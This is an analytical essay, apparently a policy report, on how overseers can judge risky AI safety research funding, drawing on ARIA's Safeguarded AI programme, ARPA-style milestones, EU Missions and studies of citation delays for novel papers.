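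One reply is to hedge, as Coefficient Giving does. Besides the team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, it has AI teams organised by theme, which fund work suited to a range of timelines. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify hedging, though. If every additional project of a given type were worth as much as the last, an overseer should put all the money into the type with the higher expected value. Spreading the money makes sense if the best projects of each type run out, which is likely when so few people can do the work.

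Hedging also has to begin early because new organisations take time to hire and plan. A funder that postpones exploratory work until it is sure there is time for it will have lost some of that time.

Another reply is to make the research faster by shortening the part of the delay that funders control. Coefficient Giving, for example, took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

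AI tools might shorten the rest. If they cut the three-year project to 18 months, its chance of being in time for a median deadline of August 2028 would rise from 33% to 58%. But companies can use the same tools to build more powerful AI. If that also halved the time to the deadline, the chance would fall back to 33%. AI therefore makes waiting safer only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the development of the systems the research is for. That seems more plausible for proofs and small experiments than for work that needs a company's largest models.

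## The case for active management with milestones and cancellation

A funder waiting for a large success wastes less money if it can find out early which projects will fail and move the researchers to something else. Supporters of the ARPA model think this is often possible.

### How the ARPA model works

A programme begins with a thesis in which the director explains why a new capability is possible and valuable and, at ARIA, why it is unlikely to appear without the agency's money. The director then divides the problem into technical areas, invites proposals for each and agrees milestones with the chosen teams. After each review, the director can expand, redirect or cancel a project.

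Jacques Carolan, who runs ARIA's neuroscience programme, told Grove that he sets milestones early and, if the science isn't working, finds out whether the team is willing to change direction. Because he oversees 19 teams, he can also see which deserve more money and which should work together, whereas a panel that meets once to rank applications can't.

Milestones are most useful when they test the part of a project most likely to make it fail. Steven Chu said his energy agency, ARPA-E, asked researchers to list everything that had to work and identify the one or two parts whose failure would end the whole project. It wanted them to work on those parts, not just the easy ones. If a crucial part failed, ARPA-E withdrew the money, but it did not hold the failure against the researchers the next time they applied.

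The risky project in the running example shows why the order of work matters. It has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 10 after three years. Suppose one crucial part takes a year and has a 25% chance of success, while the remaining routine work takes two years and has an 80% chance. The director cancels the project as soon as either part fails.

| How the team works | Average years used | Expected value per year |
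|---|---|---|
| Risky project, never cancelled | 3 | 0.67 |
| Risky project, routine work first | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| Risky project, crucial part first | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Safe one-year project | 1 | 0.80 |

Testing the crucial part first makes the risky project the better use of a team's time, because three quarters of such projects end after a year and free their teams for new work. The director could even wrongly cancel half of the projects whose crucial part works and still do as well as with safe projects.

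The example assumes that a year is long enough to test the crucial part and that the team can start something else immediately. Neither assumption is certain to hold in AI safety. An obstacle like obfuscated arguments may become clear only after researchers have fixed several easier problems.

Milestones can also push teams to do their work in the wrong order. A team that starts with the routine work has an 80% chance of two good years, while a team that starts with the crucial part has a 75% chance of losing its grant after one year. An overseer who counted milestones met would prefer the first team. Chu's policy of not holding failure against researchers is meant to weaken this incentive but can't remove it, because a cancelled team still loses its current funding.

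Chu gave Grove no figures for how many projects ARPA-E cancelled or what became of the ideas behind them. His account explains the procedure well but isn't evidence that the procedure works better than leaving researchers alone. The MIT comparison of DARPA with other agencies can't settle this either, because DARPA's awards were much larger on average as well as more closely managed.

### The plan for Safeguarded AI

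ARIA applied the model to AI safety with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that it launched in 2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. Its founding director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, argued in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that the usual safety tests can reveal a problem but can't show that none remains, because nobody can try every way of using a model. He wanted a mathematical proof that would cover a whole range of conditions, including untested ones.

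He called his method a gatekeeper. For an electricity grid, for example, people and AI systems would write a mathematical model of the grid and a limit on the chance of harm. One limit in the thesis requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. AI systems would then train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit. A small, simple program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it. People would still have to audit the model of the grid, since a proof about an inaccurate model could be worthless in practice.

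Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common doubt.

| Technical area | The doubt | Planned demonstration | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can define real-world safety mathematically | A modelling tool that experts can use without being mathematicians | Expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI system couldn't compete economically | A simulated controller that outperforms uncertified ones and copes better with shocks | Cancelled it |
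| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | A working deployment in a real organisation | Cancelled the second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

He thought that success in any one area would make the programme valuable. Above all, he hoped that companies and governments would agree to use the most powerful AI only with such guarantees. He thought this agreement was plausible if the approach could reduce the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years while delivering more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

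In the thesis, he also planned for teams in the applications area to build the performance measures for the machine-learning group, so that the group could not set its own test. He would judge the theorists mainly by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective reviews. He expected them to change problems every quarter, or even every month, if that made sense. It may be normal for theorists to go a quarter without a result, but time spent on the wrong question is still wasted, so this is a reasonable way to review theory.

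### Two cancellations and a new thesis

In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant for all the machine-learning work. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a British non-profit with strong security and at least £3.6 million in outside commitments. Applicants had to submit 30 to 50 pages by 1 October. ARIA had already paid a few teams to prepare full proposals.

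ARIA then stopped the selection. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled that it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the process so close to the deadline. When he mentioned to colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, the chief technology officer asked whether they should just stop, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed.

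ARIA had not yet chosen a team, so no team had missed a milestone. Dalrymple changed his mind because four or five AI models in a row had exceeded his expectations, as had their results in tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities the grant would have paid for, so the project might have succeeded technically but made very little difference.

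This is a strong example of what active management can do. The winning team could easily have met its milestones despite the problem, because general progress in AI would have helped. Waiting for results would have meant spending the money first.

It is harder to say whether Dalrymple's forecast was right. ARIA later cited a benchmark on which off-the-shelf AI models wrote provably correct programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. This gives his forecast some support, but writing correct programs is a different task from modelling an electricity grid or training a controller for one. The call had asked applicants to measure what existing tools could do and to predict how much their own work and general AI progress would improve on that by the end of 2027. A similar dated forecast from ARIA would let an overseer check whether the missing abilities arrived without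 the grant.

By May 2026, ARIA had also dropped the second phase of the applications area, which was meant to produce working systems for physical infrastructure and industry. ARIA explains on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, and that demonstration matters less if anyone can get the powerful AI. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few.

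Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist since before it began, took over as director. Her May 2026 revision of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million to tools. Besides AI progress, she cited the fact that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into. An overseer assessing whether Safeguarded AI has succeeded must now first decide which thesis to judge it by.

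ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets an unusually short review cycle of eight weeks for the new cybersecurity work. Teams spend six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it has certain security properties. An independent team then spends a week trying to break it, and in the last week the builders study the results and choose a new target with ARIA. There is time for about eight cycles between September 2026 and the end of November 2027. ARIA planned to spend £20 million on the call and has since announced eight projects with £22 million in funding.

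### What a count would have shown

An overseer who counted awards would have seen steady progress and little sign of the most important decision in the programme's history, which was to cancel the machine-learning grant. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards for theory, according to Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects. Nine more teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The cancelled grant was about 30% of the programme's budget but would have added only one award to the count, and the eight cybersecurity projects more than made up for it.

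A count of papers would probably have been no better. The 22 theory projects are supposed to produce one document together, a dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing models, safety limits and proofs. The theorists could publish dozens of papers without finishing it. Dalrymple had also wanted the machine-learning group to keep most of its inventions secret, because they could help people misuse AI. The group's money went to open-source tools instead, so the change may well increase the number of publications even if it doesn't improve safety.

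Counts of activity have the same weakness. One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified promising uses for the programme's methods. The team is still working with industrial partners, but ARIA has cancelled the phase meant to turn such work into deployed products.

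It is less clear whether the programme became more or less exploratory. The tools are ambitious. Ammann calls them "long-horizon technical bets" and compares her highest hopes for them to the relational model, the 1970 idea that underlies most modern databases. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had previously offered £14.2 million for the software and interfaces, so another £18 million for tools is a large increase.

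The applications moved the other way. Ammann describes them as applying "current capability" to important problems, and DARPA had already shown that software of this kind can withstand attack. Dalrymple said he favoured information technology partly because it gives faster feedback. ARIA has also postponed the attempt to have a provably safe AI system run something physical, the least certain part of the original plan.

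On balance, the programme probably became less exploratory. The decision may still have been right, because exploration is worth funding only when it might find something that others would not have found anyway. But an overseer who saw more results after the change should not conclude that the researchers had become more productive, because some of the increase would come from choosing work that produces results sooner.

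### ARIA's interim measures

ARIA's three interim measures are community, capability and capital flows, and each can miss something important. Pippy James told Grove that community means bringing together people from different disciplines who might otherwise never have met. Safeguarded AI has done this with specialists in logic, probability and the mathematics of complex systems, who are working toward a shared language.

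Attendance at meetings would be a poor measure of such a community. Dalrymple's test of whether researchers build on one another's work is better, but when ARIA pays everyone involved, they may do so because their contracts encourage it. Use of the work by people without ARIA funding would be stronger evidence.

For AI research, the capability measure needs a comparison with what would have happened without the team's work. If a team's proof-writing tool solves twice as many problems as it did a year earlier, the whole improvement may come from a new commercial model inside it. The team would need to run the old tool with the new model to find out what its own work had added.

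Capital flows, such as new companies and investment, are easier to count but perhaps the easiest to misread. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) credits the agency's funding with eight new British start-ups and seven new British subsidiaries of foreign firms. Some firms had set up in Britain only shortly before their awards. Amin and Wichers's investigation with the Guardian, *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, found that Normal Computing set up its British arm three weeks before its £6 million ARIA deal began. The venture capital firm Pillar VC incorporated a British subsidiary a day before it received a £10.9 million award to run fellowships for AI researchers.

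ARIA replied that it funds international organisations to bring scientific capabilities to Britain, and that its contracts protect the benefits. The subsidiaries could prove valuable, but a firm's decision to open an office to receive a grant only shows that the grant was attractive. An overseer needs to know whether the office would stay open without it. The measure also favours research that someone can sell. An investor has little reason to fund a proof that a training method is unsafe, even if the proof persuades every AI company to stop using it.

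The annual report also shows how easily an agency can switch measures. ARIA aimed to have six programmes in delivery by December but had only three under way by the end of the year. It says it adapted its timetable and concentrated on funding commitments, signing £219 million of contracts against a target of £208 million. ARIA did report the missed target, and it may have had good reasons to delay. But signed contracts are an input, and the agency spent just £16.5 million on research that year.

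### Who judges the director?

The ARPA model gives directors a conflict of interest. A director who chose the problem, the approach and the teams has a motive to believe the work is going well. ARIA requires directors and other reviewers to step aside from decisions about applicants with whom they have a conflict, but this doesn't address a director's attachment to their own thesis. Dalrymple, for example, had spent five years developing the ideas behind his thesis.

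The best reply is that Dalrymple himself gave up an £18 million part of his plan when the evidence no longer supported it, and said publicly that he had needed a colleague to suggest stopping. Officials who had to defend a fixed plan to a committee might have chosen the best applicant anyway.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because a director can be honest about which part of the thesis is failing and still be too confident about the rest. The £18 million stayed inside the programme and went to another part of Dalrymple's original plan. The interview describes a decision by four people, all at ARIA, and doesn't mention anyone asking whether a different programme could have used the money better.

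Changing direction also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If directors can replace goals whenever circumstances change, the director of a failing programme can always switch to a goal it is about to meet. ARIA reduces this danger by keeping the old thesis online next to the new one, so anyone can compare them. In the old thesis, Dalrymple promised a demonstration that would improve on existing operations in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. In the new one, Ammann promises "credible proof points" on important systems and the tools that make them possible, which leaves more room for argument about whether the programme has delivered what was promised.

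The cybersecurity projects have a stricter test, since the attackers either break the software or fail to. ARIA won't let the same organisation build and attack, so at least some of the people judging the work come from outside the organisation that did it. But an attack doesn't show whether the software was worth protecting. Builders who expect an attack in week seven have a reason to propose something small, and only ARIA's staff can insist on a harder target. Since the target changes every eight weeks, a rising success rate could mean better methods or easier targets.

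DARPA's HACMS programme, which inspired this work, used a similar test. Its researchers used mathematical proofs to secure the software of real vehicles, including a helicopter that carried a crew, and the software held up when experts attacked it. This was a good measure of whether the methods worked, but it showed little about whether anyone else could afford to use them. About a decade later, ARIA describes the same methods as too slow and expensive for most people to rely on. Verifying the 9,300-line core of an operating system that HACMS used took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

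ARIA has learned from this to some extent. It says the ultimate test of the cybersecurity work is whether operators of critical infrastructure and other users adopt it, and it chooses teams partly for their ability to get their software into use. However, Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, and she is the first author of the paper that Ammann cites as evidence that HACMS succeeded. Her experience probably makes her a better judge of the technical work than almost any minister or auditor. But she is also the person best placed to cancel the projects, and her reputation rests partly on the idea behind them.

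An outside reviewer with no stake in the thesis could check the director's judgement without taking over the programme. The reviewer would need to see the original forecasts, the projects ARIA rejected and the reasons for each cancellation. They could report once a year, while the director kept the power to act in between. This wouldn't slow decisions down, because ARIA could still stop a selection in one conversation and would only have to explain the decision to the reviewer later.

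## The case for judging the mission, and what innovation policy has learned

A programme can cancel weak projects promptly and finish good ones without making any difference to the problem it exists to solve. For example, ARIA's cybersecurity teams could build software that no attacker breaks while hospitals and power companies keep using the old kind. Advocates of mission-oriented innovation policy would call that a failure, however good the research was. They want an overseer to name a change in the world, pay for several ways of bringing it about, and judge the whole effort by whether the change happens.

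### A fixed goal and open routes

The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2018) recommended this approach to the European Commission, which runs the EU's research programmes, in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*. She set out five criteria for choosing a mission and repeated them in *Governing Missions*, a later report on how to run one. A mission should be bold and matter widely to society, have a measurable target with a deadline, be ambitious but realistic, involve many disciplines and sectors, and leave room for several bottom-up solutions.

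The criteria are strict about the goal but leave the method open. A mission's target has a date, as a milestone does, but it describes the problem rather than the research. Researchers who miss the target can't count their papers as success, and those who reach it by an unexpected method have still succeeded.

The best-known model for a mission is the American moon landing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises on economic policy, points out that such moonshots set a technological challenge, whereas current missions combine technological and social ones. This makes current missions harder to judge than the moon landing, where anyone could see whether the astronauts had returned. *Impact Assessment of Mission-Oriented Policies*, a 2021 review for the German government by Wittmann, Yorulmaz and Hufnagl, uses a definition of missions that covers regulation as well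 as funding and runs from research to the sale of finished products.

Counting results across such a portfolio can mislead even if every result is real. Suppose it has five independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success. If each is a different route to the same goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If each instead supplies a different part that the goal needs, the chance that all five succeed is about 0.03%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

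The overseer therefore needs to know how the projects fit together. The OECD's *Delivering on mission co-developed strategic agendas* recommends writing a theory of change, which explains how each activity should lead toward the goal, and then adjusting the portfolio to suit it. In one Swedish scheme, the innovation agency Vinnova ranks proposals by scientific quality and business case. Outside partnerships then choose the passing proposals that best fit their theory of change, so one that fills a gap can be chosen over a higher-ranked one. The OECD's *Proactive portfolio management in mission-oriented innovation policy* (2025) reports that many missions lack the skills and tools to manage a portfolio this way, and that the flexibility it requires often conflicts with the rules of public administration.

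The OECD also wants evaluators to compare what a project achieved with what would have happened without public money, and to compare the mission with ordinary innovation policy, in which separate schemes fund separate projects. It calls this double additionality. An evaluator of the Alignment Project would first ask what its 60 projects produced that their researchers would not have produced anyway. The evaluator would then ask whether choosing and managing the projects together achieved more than 60 unconnected grants would have, after allowing for the extra administration.

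### What evaluators have found hard

Governments have launched more than 260 missions since the late 2010s, according to the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*. Many seem to have begun without a way to tell whether they were working. *Missions for Governance* (2022), by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, cites a survey of practitioners in more than 40 countries. Only a quarter had a clearly defined target, and only a tenth had a clear plan for monitoring and evaluation.

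Even with a plan, it is hard to credit one programme with a change that has many causes. If a city's emissions fall, the reason might be the mission, a national subsidy, the price of gas, or electric buses the mayor had already ordered. The usual remedy is a control group, but *Order in Innovation* (Ho, Price and colleagues, 2023) argues that innovation has no natural controls because ideas are so easy to adopt. If unfunded researchers read the funded ones' papers and improve their own work, the two groups will look alike and the programme will seem to have achieved nothing.

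A mission's goals can also shift. The OECD, in *Monitoring and evaluation of mission‑oriented innovation policies*, describes missions as having "unclear and evolving boundaries". Janssen, Torrens and colleagues (2021), in *The promises and premises of mission-oriented innovation policy*, treat this change as inherent to missions, which have to keep responding to governments, markets and the public. Adapting in this way is sensible for the people running a mission, but their overseer may end up comparing this year's results with a goal from two years ago. Wittmann and colleagues recount that Dutch officials had planned to evaluate a scheme called Top Sectors with quantitative indicators, but the plan needed a major revision once the scheme's aims moved toward benefits for society.

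A programme's benefits arrive at different times, some perhaps after it has ended, so there is no obviously right year to measure them. The OECD reports wide agreement that conventional evaluation doesn't suit missions because it concentrates on accountability when learning matters more. An overseer should be a little wary of this argument, since DARPA used a similar one to avoid an evaluation. The OECD accepts that missions must still prove their worth soon. It consulted the people who run 30 mission schemes, and the weakness they mentioned most often was trouble with monitoring and evaluation.

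Putting existing research under a new heading is also an easy way to look mission-oriented. Wittmann and colleagues suspect that some missions are "old wine in new bottles". They cite an analysis of seven programmes and policies, none of which met all the criteria for a mission.

### The EU Missions

The European Union launched five Missions in September 2021 as part of Horizon Europe, its research programme. Their activities from 2021 to 2023 took 10% of the budget of the programme's second pillar, which covers global challenges and industrial competitiveness.

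The Missions look poor when judged by measured output. In its *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), the European Commission counted 33 peer-reviewed papers and one patent or similar right from Mission projects, compared with 3,026 papers from the second pillar. The Missions received a tenth of the money but produced about a hundredth as many papers. The comparison is unfair, because much of the Missions' work is trying out solutions in real places, and only 6.6% of all Horizon Europe projects had finished. The Missions' own goals ought to be a better test.

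| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Progress by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral and smart cities | 53 cities with approved plans, none yet climate-neutral |
| Climate adaptation | Support 150 regions and communities in becoming resilient | 145 regions receiving support |
| Soil | 100 living labs and lighthouses, which test and demonstrate ways to improve soil | First 25 living labs |
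| Ocean | Restore the ocean and waters | 225 demonstration sites |
| Cancer | Improve the lives of more than 3 million people | Number unknown; 20 clinical trials with over 3,000 patients |

The Adaptation Mission appears to be 97% of the way to its goal, but only because the goal is to support regions, which can receive support for years and still flood. The soil goal has the same weakness, since it counts test sites rather than healthy soil. The Cancer Mission has a goal that matters more to people, but its staff can't yet report how close they are because they haven't settled what counts as improving the life of someone whose cancer may return after treatment. The EU's separate plan for fighting cancer has a similar problem. Table.Media's *Fighting cancer* (2026) reports that auditors found few measurable targets in it.

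The Cities Mission comes closest to what Mazzucato asked for. The Commission has a definition of climate neutrality and could report that no city had met it. It would still be hard to tell how much of any later success was due to the Mission. The Commission chose 112 cities from 377 that had expressed interest, and many of them may already have been planning to cut emissions. An expert group likewise found that countries took up the Missions faster where the goals matched their existing policies.

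EU law required indicators and milestones for each Mission. More than three years after the launch, the Commission had not finished the framework for monitoring and evaluating the Missions, and the progress figures came from the Missions' own secretariats. In a public consultation, 20% of respondents were satisfied with the Missions' progress, 12% were dissatisfied, and about two thirds had no firm view.

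The Commission has nevertheless proposed keeping the Missions in its next research programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034 with a total budget of €175 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors (2026). That may be the right decision, but the Commission can hardly base it on evidence that the Missions are reaching their goals.

### Does money redirect science?

A mission works only if researchers change what they do in response to it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH data to estimate how much money this takes. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow one, such as brain tumours in children.

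Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Myers wrote on a London School of Economics blog that both effects faded after four to five years.

He also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. For each competition, he measured how far scientists' earlier work was from the topic on offer and looked at who applied. If scientists whose work is far from a topic apply only when a lot of money is available, he can infer how costly they find the change. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before making a new project 30% different from earlier work. Changes of that size are common in the data, but none of the NIH's usual grants pays that much.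 Targeted grants may still be worth the expense, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

The Alignment Project's typical grants are far below $4 million. But an economist or a mathematician can probably switch topics for less than a biomedical scientist, whose laboratory and long specialised training are tied to a topic. Small grants may also attract people who barely have to switch, such as Bergemann and Morris, who are applying ideas from their own field to a new problem. Such grants are a cheap way to bring new methods into AI safety, but if Myers's results apply here, many of these researchers will return to their old topics when the money runs out. Resolution avoids some of this problem by hiring people to work only on AI safety.

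Researchers can also change their proposals more than their research. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) compared EU health funding with three NIH schemes for collaborative projects in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*. The EU sets new priorities about every seven years and invites proposals on chosen topics, whereas the NIH schemes leave more of the choice to scientists. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues trained software to sort 26,510 projects, including some from the EU's investigator-led grants, into five types ranging from basic biomedicine to health policy, then sorted the resulting papers the same way.

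In the EU's programme for 2008 to 2014, basic biomedicine was one of several types of project with roughly equal shares. In the next programme, it made up less than 5% of projects, while more than a third concerned health management and policy. The share of basic biomedicine changed far less in the NIH scheme with the most basic research, falling from 72% to 67%. EU-funded papers shifted in the same direction as the projects, but much less, and basic biomedicine remained a large part of them.

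Applicants may have described their work in the funder's language and then carried on much as before. But applied projects often need basic research, and journals still reward it, so papers could lag behind proposals even if applicants were sincere. Proposals and papers are also different kinds of writing, which may explain some of the gap. The software agreed with experts on only 82% of test project descriptions, though the fall in basic projects is probably too large for such errors to explain.

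An overseer who wants to know whether a programme has changed direction should therefore read what its researchers publish as well as their project descriptions. This matters for a move toward riskier research because researchers can easily call a proposal exploratory without changing the work they do.

A much longer record also suggests that research changes course slowly. *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (Orsanigo, Louf and colleagues, 2026) mapped projects from all nine EU research programmes since 1984. The range of topics widened, but the work stayed concentrated along established lines. This was measured against projects scattered at random across the map. No sensible funder would choose projects that way, so the result doesn't show that the EU explored too little.

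### Can anyone direct discovery?

Some scientists think that missions are the wrong way to fund discovery, however well funded the missions are. Austen Ganley, a biologist at the University of Auckland, makes this case in *Mission-led funding is mission impossible*, his April 2026 response to a plan to organise New Zealand's science funding around four missions. He accepts that missions are good for development, the stage when people turn an idea into a solution. His example is the atomic bomb, which the American government set out to build after physicists had worked out the theory. But he argues that nobody can predict where such ideas will come from. Yeast can't get cancer, yet research on yeast revealed the "brakes" on cell growth that cancer cells escape, and this led to treatments.

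He also cites the history of AI. For decades, researchers tried to make computers manipulate symbols as they thought people did, but computers eventually succeeded by learning from vast numbers of examples. This supports a narrower conclusion than Ganley's. Both groups of researchers wanted intelligent machines but disagreed about how to build them, so a mission that fixed the goal and paid for both approaches could have succeeded. The yeast example is stronger, because a panel choosing projects for a cancer mission might well have rejected the yeast research.

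New Zealand's missions are also unusually easy to criticise. One of them, "healthy people and a thriving society", has no target or date as worded, so it fails Mazzucato's own test. Ganley would use missions only for development and fund exploration through open competition, judged only on the quality of the idea.

There is some evidence that missions can start discoveries too. Ho and colleagues traced the papers, patents and clinical trials behind eight vaccines and found that mission-oriented funders tended to initiate early-stage research. But they began with approved vaccines, so they left out missions that produced nothing. They also followed citations back only three steps, so they may have missed older discoveries by people who had no vaccine in mind.

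### How AI safety compares

The Alignment Project already resembles a mission in that UK AISI set two questions, invited researchers from many disciplines to answer them and left the methods open. It lacks a measurable target with a date, so an overseer could judge whether its answers are interesting but not whether there are enough of them.

Credit for a reduction in harm from AI would be as hard to assign as credit for a reduction in a city's emissions. If AI systems cause less harm in 2030 than people now expect, the reason might be a proof from Resolution, a company's own tests, a new law, or slower progress in AI. A comparison between funded and unfunded groups would also miss part of the benefit, because safety researchers publish much of their work and unfunded groups can use it.

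Goals shift even faster in AI safety. The EU's goal of climate-neutral cities still makes sense years after its launch, but ARIA replaced the thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme about two years in. An AI safety mission could try to avoid this by choosing a goal that doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI system, though such a goal would probably be vaguer. Long delays also do more harm when goals shift this quickly.

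Both fields also struggle to put research into use. The OECD found that few missions include ways to scale up the solutions they help to develop. Resolution has the same gap, since an AI company would have to test its algorithms at full scale. A funder following the mission approach would plan for that step from the start, perhaps by paying for the large tests or by asking a regulator to require them. But Laatsit, Grillitsch and Fünfschilling (2025) argue in *Great expectations* that innovation policy has limits as a tool for solving society's problems. Research funding may not be able to stop a company from releasing a model it has not made safe.

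### Where the comparison breaks down

A city can add up its emissions, but AI safety has no agreed measure of the end state. The limit on harm in Dalrymple's thesis applies to one AI system in one modelled setting and can't be added up across the world. Safety benchmarks also have flaws.

An overseer could choose a nearer goal instead, such as having two leading AI companies train their models by 2030 with a method that outside experts agree overcomes obfuscated arguments. This goal has a target and a date, and it leaves the choice of method to researchers. But it has the same weakness as the soil Mission's test sites, because someone would still have to show that reaching it seriously reduces the risk.

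Mazzucato argued in Social Europe that industrial policy is less open to capture by particular industries when it focuses on solving problems. AI safety is a hard test of that claim because the companies that create the risk also fund and carry out much of the research. A city may depend on energy companies to cut its emissions, but it can measure those emissions without the companies' permission, whereas a researcher can't test a training method on the most capable models without a company's help.

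Even if OpenAI has no say in what the Alignment Project funds, it will decide whether to use the results. A company also has a motive to prefer a definition of success that its current models already meet, so an overseer outside the companies should set the goal. One advantage of involving the companies is that research done close to the people who train the models may be used sooner.

Success may also be visible only as harm that didn't happen. Suppose research halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without one then rises from about 90% to 95%, so five quiet years would be almost as likely if the research had achieved nothing. Even fifty quiet years would be only 1.7 times as likely with the research as without it.

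The EU's adaptation Mission faces a milder version of this problem. A region that hasn't flooded may be well protected or may just have had dry weather, but engineers can compare the height of its flood walls with that of past floods. There is no such record of AI catastrophes. An overseer could count smaller AI incidents instead, but better monitoring would find more of them, so the count might rise even as the systems became safer.

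## Does riskier research lower measured output, and for how long?

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes a programme has prevented, so most overseers will keep counting papers, tools and milestones. These counts can drop when a programme takes on riskier research, because more projects fail and those that succeed take longer. Researchers who enter a new topic also need time to learn it, and they may spend more of their time on things nobody counts, such as software, skills and negative results.

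The running example isolates the effects of failure and delay. In it, a programme starts 100 safe projects a year and publishes about 80 results a year. From year 1, it makes half of its new projects risky. It still publishes 80 results that year, because they come from projects it started the year before. In years 2 and 3, it publishes only the results of 50 safe projects. Risky projects start to finish in time for year 4 and add about ten results a year from then on.

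| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Each year from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Value if a risky success is worth 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| Value if a risky success is worth 3 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The count never returns to 80, because 50 risky projects produce ten successes, whereas 50 safe ones would have produced 40. Of the 40 results missing in year 2, ten are late and the other 30 will never arrive.

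If a risky success is worth 10, the programme has more than made up for its lost value by the end of year 5. If a risky success is worth only 3, the programme loses value every year and never makes it up. The counts are identical in both cases, so the overseer can't use them to judge whether the change was a good idea. That depends on whether a risky success is worth more than 4, the point at which yearly value returns to 80.

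A slower change makes the dip shallower but longer. Suppose the programme moves only ten more of its yearly starts to risky projects each year, until 50 are risky. The count then goes 80, 72, 64, 58, 52 and 46 before settling at 50. Its lowest point is higher than with the faster change, but the overseer sees the count fall five times in a row.

The example also assumes that the programme can hire. By year 3 it has 150 risky projects and 50 safe ones under way, which takes twice as many teams as before. If it could not hire and put half of its 100 teams on risky work, it would average about 43 results a year, with a total value of about 73. Total value, as well as the count, would then be permanently lower, even with each risky success worth 10.

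### How long recognition takes

An overseer who counts citations instead of papers has to wait even longer. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured the delay using 661,643 research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields. They treated a paper as novel if its references included two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs that were rarely cited alongside the same third journals, since these were presumably harder to combine.

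One of the papers they describe explained how valproic acid, an old drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, which put the paper in the most novel 1% of its field. The discovery connected research on the drug with work on how cells switch genes on and off, and it led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

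Only 11% of the papers made any new combination. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for novelty, and moderately novel if it made a new combination but ranked below the top 1%. They compared both groups with ordinary papers, allowing for differences in field, number of authors, international collaboration and number of references.

| Chance of being in the most cited 1% of the field | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
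|---|---|---|
| Lower than for ordinary papers | When counting less than 3 years of citations | When counting less than 5 years |
| Clearly higher than for ordinary papers | From year 4 | From year 9 |
| Difference in odds after 15 years | 57% higher | 13% higher |

The 57% increase is small in absolute terms. An ordinary paper has roughly a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, so a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance.

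Highly novel papers owed their success almost entirely to citations from other fields. For the first seven years they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in their own field, and after that they were about equally likely. In other fields, their odds of being among the most cited after 15 years were 95% higher than those of ordinary papers. A panel of specialists from a paper's own field may therefore be poorly placed to judge it, especially early on.

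This delay comes on top of the time the research itself takes. If a three-year project starts in late 2026 and leads to a highly novel paper, the paper would come out in 2029 and might not pull ahead of ordinary papers in citations until 2033. Recognition may come faster in AI, where researchers usually post their papers online before a journal or conference accepts them, but this could help ordinary papers just as much.

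Wang and colleagues studied published papers, so they couldn't see the risky projects that produced nothing. Their measure also misses some kinds of risk. A mathematician who spends five years trying to prove something with familiar methods is taking a large risk, but the eventual paper may cite only familiar combinations of journals and score zero. This matters for AI safety because much of its exploratory work consists of trying to prove things.

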